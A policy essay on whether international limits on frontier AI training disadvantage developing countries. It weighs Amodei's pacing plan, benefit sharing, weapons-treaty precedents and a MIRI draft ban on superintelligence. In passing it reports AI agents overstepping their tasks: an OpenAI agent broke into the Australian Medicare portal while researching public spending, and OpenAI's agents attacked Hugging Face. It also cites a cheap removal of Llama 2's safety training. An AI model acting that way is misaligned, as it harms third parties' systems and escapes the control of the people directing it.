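The Montreal Protocol's grace period also gave developing countries something different from what late AI developers want. It gave them longer to give up CFCs and let them use more in the meantime for what the treaty calls "basic domestic needs", but every country eventually had to stop using them. Late AI developers want to reach the frontier and stay there. Poor countries also used only small amounts of CFCs, which did little damage, whereas a frontier model is as dangerous in one country as in another. A similar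 exemption for AI would therefore have to end near the frontier, just when it became most valuable.

A capped company might also move its training to an exempt country. If an American developer could escape its limit this way, the exemption would protect that developer, and the host country would get little but a data centre. OpenAI already has a large computing project in Abu Dhabi. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the company that owns the model, wherever its chips are.

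Climate negotiators tried to repeat Montreal's success and mostly failed. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also committing developing ones to limits in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, bound only rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Fossil fuels were a big business, and senators feared losing industry to China. American politicians now have the same fear about AI, so Kyoto is probably a closer parallel than Montreal. Leaders will accept a limit that binds them first only if the burden is small enough, or the danger without it frightening enough, that they are willing to lose ground to others.

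### Amodei's plan and its lead

Dario Amodei's pacing proposal is the most detailed offer from a leading developer to go first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
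2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He had changed his mind about slowing down because of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

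That clause was presumably meant to reassure Washington and investors. A reader in Islamabad will take it to mean that the gap won't close, since nobody gives up their lead. The plan also offers little to China, the only country close behind. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would slow down and still not get the best chips. Two days after the first essay, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in its headline that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

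Countries further behind have less to fear. Amodei's November framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the plan (Parekh, 2026). A developer 500 times behind would have no obligations under it, and the United States could lose much of its lead over such a developer and still be ahead nine years later. The plan therefore passes the easy half of the test by leaving late developers alone, but it does not try to help them catch up.

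The choice of measure may help the leading developers a little. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. By November he preferred the second, as Parekh notes. Under that rule, a leader could still improve its models as fast as it could make them safe. A latecomer that reached the same capability would have to show the same safeguards, but the leaders would by then have years of practice and large safety teams. Latecomers could meet the requirement more easily if safety methods were published than if they were kept secret.

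### Karpf's objection

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also head leading companies, quickly backed pacing in general but stopped short of helping to work out the details. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks the idea fails on those details.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei means what he says, but adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to put that off. Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of its rivals, and that Anthropic will revise them once they get in its way.

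Karpf's sharpest objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Without that force, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He expects that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will sooner or later apply for a job there. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he proposes instead that companies be held liable when their products break into other people's systems. He argues that if the rules are strictly enforced, companies will slow themselves down.

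The best answer is that Amodei had called for government enforcement before Karpf complained that it was missing, which is hard to describe as an industry asking to regulate itself. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block a release. The November framework goes further and would let an agency stop a training run inside a company, while leaving liability unchanged. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they have complied with safety law, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

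This reply does not refute the charge that the rules would suit Anthropic, and the company's conduct since then offers evidence for both sides. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks the law should require. It also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, moved staff to security work and paused the general release of new frontier models. A six-week delay matters when, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet he calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may be waiting for a law that also binds its rivals before it does more, or it may have reached the limit of what its shareholders will accept. We can't know which unless such a law takes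 effect.

Karpf's remedy leaves a gap for late developers, because liability protects only people who can sue. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' claims to India's courts, and the company settled in 1989 for $470 million, a few hundred dollars per claimant. An American liability law for AI would bind the leading developers first, but a hospital in Lahore might struggle to sue under it.

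Amodei and Karpf also say little in their schemes about who else should have a vote. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly would meet the authority claim more fully than anything Amodei or Karpf proposes, but it is much harder to see what would make the US or Chinese government obey it.

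### What binds the leaders now

As of early December 2026, no law in force makes a leading developer train more slowly. The binding rules in the EU, California and a few other American states mostly concern risk assessment and disclosure. China makes companies register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and much of the review concerns political content.

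In late September, six leading AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

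Congress has drafted limits but passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the twofold limit in the table because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. However, it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

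The companies' own promises have a mixed record. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone while others raced ahead would not make anyone safer. That reasoning may be sound, but the company most willing to go first had already decided once not to go alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, endorses limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that the plan names no enforcer and no role for government.

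The leading AI companies are in the United States and China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement commits either country to a cap, a speed limit or an inspection.

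## The reply that countries can share in AI without training frontier models

Even if the leading developers stopped advancing, few developing countries could afford to catch up with them. Some defenders of limits reply that these countries don't need to catch up, because most of what AI can do for a poor country comes from using models in clinics, schools and tax offices. A country can use a model it did not train, much as most countries fly aircraft they did not build. A limit on frontier training would then do these countries little harm, provided that the models, or the wealth the models produce, still reached them.

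Stauffacher (2026) writes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that adapting open models to a country's languages, laws, farming and health services brings most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost. He doesn't measure this, but economic history gives the claim some support. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that consumers got most of the rest. The companies' share could be much higher for frontier AI if a handful of them faced no new competitors, which critics fear a limit would cause.

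### Training, running and adapting

A computer running a model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads or writes. Training takes about six per weight for each token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Adapting a finished model, also called fine-tuning, means training it a little further on a small set of new examples.

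The table gives rough costs for a mid-sized model with 70 billion weights, based on the same chip and rental price as the earlier estimates of what catching up would cost.

| Task | Text processed | Operations | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | $8.8 million |
| Adapt | 50 million tokens | 2.1×10^19 | $29 |
| Answer one question | 2,000 tokens | 2.8×10^14 | $0.0004 |

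Adapting this model takes 1/300,000 as much computation as training it. At the same rates, a training run the size of the largest known runs of 2025 would cost about $700 million. The figure for answering a question is too low, probably by several times, because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

Training a frontier model and using a finished one also take different skills. A frontier developer employs hundreds of specialists, the best of whom can earn over $1 million a year. A few good engineers can run a finished model, but adapting one also takes people who know the subject, such as doctors who write and check thousands of examples. This work usually costs far more than the computation.

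Adapting an existing model can teach it a country's treatment guidelines or improve its Hausa, but it adds little general reasoning ability that the original training did not produce. Nigeria's N-ATLAS, which Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) holds up as an example, adapts Meta's Llama 3 to Nigerian languages, so its makers needed Meta to train Llama first.

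### Why anyone would share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest survey of what sharing could mean, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Leading countries and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

They find three motives for sharing AI. One is economic growth in poorer countries. Another is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical and applies mainly to the leading states, which can use sharing to win customers and allies, persuade other governments to adopt safety standards or help enforce export controls, and make losing the race less harmful to a rival. The sums so far have been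 small. The United States pledged $100 million through one partnership, and between January 2020 and September 2023 its export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

The motives of a country sharing AI can conflict directly with those of the country receiving it. A country that wants self-determination fears depending on a foreign supplier. Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge in a summary of the GovAI report that a leading state may see that dependence as an advantage.

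The other main framework, Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It is based on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This approach treats the benefits as something recipients are owed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative appeals to an internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of science, and argues that leading states also have their own reason to share, because exclusion could cause deep instability.

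The two frameworks also treat danger differently. GovAI weighs it against the benefits of sharing. The Oxford definition includes safety, so a country that is refused a dangerous model has not been denied its share. That makes sharing easier to combine with a frontier limit. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and late developers who have no part in that decision can object to it, as they do to limits.

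### One health service, five forms of sharing

Suppose a health ministry wants a diagnostic service for nurses in rural clinics. A nurse would describe the symptoms in a local language, upload an X-ray, and get a list of likely diagnoses and advice on whether to refer the patient. The clinics would use it 20 million times a year. The ministry could get help in five forms, each giving it more control over the model than the last.

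**Revenue.** If the ministry receives money, it can buy whatever it needs most, and it may decide that nurses would do more good than software. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, which argues for going beyond the clause, discusses a threshold of about 1% of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made, so the ministry could go a long time without receiving anything. The money also wouldn't give it a say over any model. If it decides to spend the money on AI, it still has to choose among the other forms.

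**API access.** The ministry could start using the strongest models almost at once, without owning any chips. According to Dennis and colleagues' figures, a leading model cost about $18 in January 2025 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. At 1,000 tokens each way, a consultation would cost 1.8 cents and a year's service $360,000, excluding the cost of processing images, and prices have fallen quickly since. A government can afford this more easily than its citizens can afford their own subscriptions, since a $20-a-month ChatGPT account cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

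Control is the bigger problem. Patients' details go to a foreign company's servers, and the company decides which medical questions the model refuses and when to retire the version the ministry has tested. The National (2026) notes that AI diagnostic tools are less reliable for some ethnic groups. The ministry could measure such errors among its own patients, but it could correct them only as far as the company's settings allowed.

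The company could instead offer a **hosted model**, a copy with encrypted weights installed in a data centre in the ministry's country. Patients' records would stay under national law, and the service would keep working if an undersea cable broke. The ministry would pay for a licence and part of the data centre, and its contract could keep the tested version in place for some years. But the ministry could not inspect or retrain the weights, and the company could refuse to renew the licence.

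**Local computing power.** With its own chips, the ministry could run models from several suppliers and use spare capacity for other hospital work. A few dozen chips, costing roughly $1 million, should be enough, even allowing for inefficiency and for clinics all being busy in the morning. The ministry would also need electricity, cooling and engineers, and Stauffacher warns that donated hardware is useless without them. Cloud credits would avoid the building work, but the provider could withdraw them. Either way, the ministry would still need a model and could not make replacement chips.

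When a health ministry downloads an open-weight model, nobody can take its copy back. The ministry can retrain the model on its own patients' X-rays, correct errors and keep a tested version for as long as it likes. It usually pays no licence fee, but it does pay for chips and engineers, and it has no supplier to hold responsible when the model gets a diagnosis wrong. Most developers of open models don't publish their training data, but Switzerland's Apertus has open data and methods as well as open weights.

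The ministry cannot make anyone publish a successor, but so far it has had little reason to worry. In 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged the best open models to be fairly close to the best closed ones, and a service that reads X-rays could manage for years without the latest model. The ministry might reasonably run an open model for routine cases and send the hardest ones to a stronger model through an API. If it lost the API, the service would get worse but could continue.

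### More independence, more danger

Open weights are useful to attackers for the same reasons they are useful to the ministry. No one can withdraw them, watch how people use them, or stop users from training away the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Dennis and colleagues accept that capabilities spread this way are practically impossible to recall, and that the harm could entirely outweigh the benefits of sharing.

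Sharing computing power carries some of the same danger, because people can use the chips to train or run harmful models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the further worry that states may find it harder to agree on responsible uses of computing power when many of them have a lot of it. Helping a country get close to the frontier might also lead it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

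Suppliers can reduce these risks. Cloud companies can check whether a customer appears to be training a high-risk model, and engineers may be able to build controls into future chips. But each safeguard returns some control to the supplier, and nobody has found a way to avoid this for models that are dangerous in the wrong hands. Dennis and colleagues concede that such conditions can undermine the self-determination that sharing is supposed to promote.

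Much useful AI is not dangerous in that way, though. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that the benefits and risks depend heavily on the kind of access and who gets it. They also depend on the model. One that can only read chest X-rays won't help anyone make a pathogen, and publishing a general model that is weaker than those already available adds little danger. GovAI's report accordingly recommends starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications. The conflict is worst for general models near the frontier, the ones a frontier limit would cover.

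Defenders of limits therefore undercut their own offer if a limit forbids developers to publish the weights of frontier models, because open weights are the form of sharing that gives late developers the most independence. Stauffacher would apply binding rules only to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The model in the table was trained with far fewer operations. But he would also review the threshold regularly, since better methods let smaller models do more. If those methods brought dangerous abilities to a model the size of the one in the table, a responsible regulator would have to lower the threshold, and fewer new models would stay open. A defender who offers open weights as compensation for a limit should say which weights will remain open and for how long.

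### When the donor stops giving

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that sharing will change who holds power. They write that poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics. They compare AI sharing to foreign aid, which great powers use to compete for influence. Aid is a poor precedent, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Companies also change their plans. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

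A broken promise can leave a country worse off than no promise. If the ministry stopped training radiologists because it had API access, and then lost that access, it would have neither the radiologists nor the access. The GovAI report also describes how a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions and call this benefit sharing. A late developer weighing an offer should count only what it adds to what the market would have delivered without the limit.

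Several proposals are meant to make the promise binding. The weakest put a general duty into a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would limit training computation worldwide, would require states to "collaborate in good-faith" on ways to distribute AI's benefits, but its article on sharing sets no amounts or dates. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a global moratorium and a joint research institution with benefit sharing built into its governance, but argues that countries would have strong reasons to join even without access to the institution's internal research.

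In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 group of rich democracies for much more: enforceable guarantees, binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might oblige the health ministry's supplier to keep the tested version running for three years after any dispute, giving the ministry time to move to another model. But if the supplier's own government ordered it to stop, the ministry might win in court and still have no service.

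Countries that rely on foreign AI would be safer with a reserve controlled by a neutral body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as one precedent. The agency owns a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy from if its normal supply fails and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. In an AI version, the neutral body would need copies of the model weights and enough chips to run them. The leading companies would probably resist, since their weights are among their most valuable secrets and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

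Pooled funds partly protect recipients against the loss of a single donor. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, is another of the precedents that Ho and colleagues name. In June 2025 the United States said it would stop contributing. Gavi survived, but raised only a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it had asked for. Contributions required by treaty would be more reliable, but the financing options for AI that the UN Secretary-General has put to the General Assembly are voluntary, as the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. Donors could not easily take back shares they had handed over, and the fund would earn more if AI companies grew rich by automating work that poor countries now do.

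Stauffacher recommends regional computing centres modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory where European states share equipment that none could easily afford alone. A foreign company could not switch off such a centre by closing an account. But chips become outdated within several years, and if a leading state controlled their export, the members would need its permission to import new ones. The members would also have to agree on who used the machines. Duke Deep Tech, reporting on a university discussion, notes that shared computing power can protect countries' agency only if it is governed transparently and legitimately. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting, so it would be wise to use more than one site.

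The ministry would need to trust donors least if it ran an open-weight model on a regional centre's chips, because it would already have the model and a share of the machines. That would secure its current service, but the ministry would still depend on another country's developers to train and publish a better model.

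## The reply that a ban on everyone discriminates against no one

Late developers still depend on the leaders even when the leaders share AI generously, because the leaders can build systems that others can't. Some defenders of limits would end that difference by banning everyone from building the most dangerous systems. They argue that such a ban wouldn't pull up the ladder on developing countries, because no country would be allowed to climb it. They would model the ban on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which each prohibit a whole class of weapons.

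Both conventions have attracted governments that reject unequal treaties. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but they belong to both conventions. India revealed a secret stock of chemical weapons in 1997 and had destroyed it by 2009. Pakistan, which made the ladder-pulling charge at the Security Council, has therefore accepted strict limits when they applied to everyone.

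### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Each party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has, with no exemption for states that had them first.

The drafters needed a definition that would not outlaw the chemical industry. Chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water. Article II therefore counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells breaks the treaty. Because the test depends on purpose, it also covers chemicals not yet invented.

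Inspectors use three lists, called schedules, to decide where to look hardest. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states developed or used mainly as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Sarin is one of them. Any country, whether the United States or Malawi, may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection.

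The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. Each region fills its share of the council's 41 seats by election, and no member has a veto. But no government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a powerful state.

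The treaty has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association. The disarmament blog The Trench pointed out that when Angola joined in 2015, the treaty already had more members than any other treaty on a particular kind of weapon, including the NPT.

Countries with chemical weapons had until April 2007, ten years in all, to destroy them, and could get one extension of up to five years. They also had to pay for the work and for its verification, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from the Indian authority that implements the treaty. Russia and the United States, which had declared more than nine tenths of the world's total of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023), both missed the extended deadline. The other parties let them continue under inspection without a penalty,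 and only Iran voted against this. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, eleven years late.

This is good evidence for the reply. The two strongest military powers gave up far more than anyone else, spent tens of billions of dollars doing so, and let foreign inspectors watch. A late developer may fairly wonder whether it would also have been given eleven extra years, but the leaders did eventually comply.

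Inspection did not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which was destroyed under inspectors' oversight. Later OPCW investigations proved that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons, with several uses since 2014, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Other members tried for years to bring it into compliance without success, until a new Syrian government promised in 2025 to cooperate.

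### A ban without inspectors

The biological convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. It bans germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. In December 2026 António Guterres told the parties that the convention still gives them no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*).

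The Soviet Union sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention and was also its worst known violator. After ratifying the treaty, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. If nobody checks compliance, a rule that applies equally to everyone favours countries big enough to hide a violation.

Biological weapons have nevertheless spread less widely than many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. But most armies had little use for a weapon that could infect their own soldiers. Companies and governments have strong reasons to want more capable AI, so an AI ban that relied on trust would probably fare worse.

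Demands for equality have also shaped the latest attempt to repair the convention. In Geneva in August 2026, India, a developing country, proposed that any verification should work in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties", while the United States raised questions about legally binding measures.

### What the equal rules left unequal

In 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western companies, Australia brought countries together to coordinate their export controls. The Australia Group now consists of 42 mostly rich countries and the European Union. They agree on which chemicals, germs and equipment need an export licence. The list includes many fermenters of 20 litres or more, which can grow vaccine ingredients or anthrax. A vaccine maker in a country that has signed the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons may still be unable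 to import equipment because its supplier cannot get a licence.

Developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group, as a private club, restricts trade that the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions allow. Its members answer that both treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire these weapons. Both positions have some basis in the treaty text. India was one of the critics, but it joined the group in 2018.

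Both conventions also contain a promise to share technology for peaceful purposes. In the biological convention this is Article X, and *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as complying. CBW Events reports that at the August talks, exporting countries wanted to keep control over transfers, while importing countries wanted to counter refusals. India also pointed out that the proposal for a cooperation fund had at first required every party to pay, but that contributions had become voluntary as negotiators looked for consensus.

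Smallpox shows that an unequal arrangement can last under a treaty that sets the same rules for every country. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now have official stocks. In 1996 the WHO's members recommended that both destroy them in 1999, but then postponed the date.

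The biological convention does not reserve smallpox for anyone. A Nigerian laboratory developing a vaccine could pass the purpose test as easily as the American one. The restriction comes from the WHO, which has a serious safety reason for it. The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, fell ill in 1978 after the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Keeping the virus in fewer laboratories reduces the chance of another escape. But safety does not explain why the two custodians are the Cold War superpowers, or why a temporary arrangement has lasted more than 40 years. The restriction also protects less than it once did. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000.

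An AI treaty that let a few laboratories keep dangerous models for safety research might have the same history.

Powerful states have also made exceptions for themselves under the chemical weapons convention. In 1998 Congress authorised the American president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country, although the treaty permits no reservations to its articles. Egypt refuses to join as long as Israel stays outside the NPT, because giving up chemical weapons would leave Egypt without a deterrent and Israel with its nuclear one. The ban applies equally to every member, but it reduced the security of Russia and the United States less than it would reduce Egypt's, since both kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

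### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). One signatory said in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that a 2023 open letter requested.

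The statement does not set a threshold, name an inspector, or specify which public has to agree before the ban is lifted. If the consent of Americans and Chinese were enough, the authority claim would be as strong as before.

A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. Its more than 300 prominent supporters include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. The organisers endorse no particular red line but offer examples, and they cite both weapons conventions as proof that such agreements are possible. With weeks left, governments have concluded no such treaty. The closest they have come is a September declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the declaration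 and also called for a halt to AI that improves itself.

The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from both the NPT and the chemical convention.

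They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, so they limit the size of all training runs.

| Type of training | Rule in the MIRI draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | A small research model |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | GPT-3, about 3×10^23 |
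| New model, above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe applications | DeepSeek-V3, about 3×10^24 |
| More training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned | A large upgrade of an existing chatbot |

To make monitoring possible, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner whose cluster was small enough to stay undeclared could not cheat quickly. The coalition would use inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to check what the declared chips were doing. It would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them.

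Old models could keep running on monitored chips. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10^24 limit, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Since nobody can recall those copies, Scher and colleagues would restrict only further training. They would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because a cap on computation would soon have little effect if developers could build more capable models with fewer resources.

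### Who would govern the ban

The MIRI draft treaty has the same prohibitions for everyone, but the United States and China would initially control how they are run. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. They could add members and would pay the organisation's regular budget. Only the council could amend the treaty, while other parties could only make recommendations. A challenge inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

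Scher and colleagues compare their council with the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto. They defend the arrangement by arguing that no treaty could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and that a small council can revise the rules quickly when the technology changes. Those are reasons to give both countries a large say, but they do not explain why a country such as Brazil should have no vote on whether the ban ever ends.

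Egypt could refuse to sign the chemical convention and suffer little for it. Under the MIRI draft, a late developer would have no vote on the rule and could not easily stay out. Non-members could not normally buy AI chips, and a country that left would have to give up its large clusters first. If anyone, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

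A council elected by region, like the OPCW's, would answer more of the authority claim. But the American and Chinese governments would then have to let other countries outvote them on their most valuable technology, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

### Banning uses and banning systems

The red-lines campaign distinguishes how people use AI from what AI systems can do. The uses it would ban include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and social scoring. It would also ban dangerous system behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission or continuing to run when people have lost control of it and cannot shut it down.

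A ban on uses resembles the chemical treaty's purpose test. A country can own any model and train any successor, provided it doesn't use them for the forbidden purposes. The ban on AI launch decisions would bind only countries that have nuclear weapons, and a ban on autonomous weapons would most restrict the armies most likely to field them. Neither rule would make it harder for Indonesia to train a large model. This kind of ban is clearly the better answer to the ladder-pulling charge.

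A ban on particular uses does much less about loss of control. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, the company's researchers had asked it to look into public spending. Nobody had chosen to use AI for a break-in, so a rule against that use would not have forbidden anything the researchers meant to do. Uses are also hard to verify. One government can see another's data centre by satellite, but it cannot see what an army has asked a model to do, so a treaty on military uses alone could end up as unverified as the Biological Weapons Convention.

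Bans on behaviour fall somewhere in between. A developer would have to show that its model did not copy itself or resist shutdown, and leading developers have far more practice at such tests. Some of the campaign's examples would also restrict open weights, because a developer that publishes a model able to help with biological weapons cannot control who uses it.

Defenders of limits who mainly fear autonomous weapons or mass surveillance can therefore give late developers a reply with few hidden drawbacks. Those who fear a system that escapes everyone's control need to limit which systems people build, and must then address the leaders' head start.

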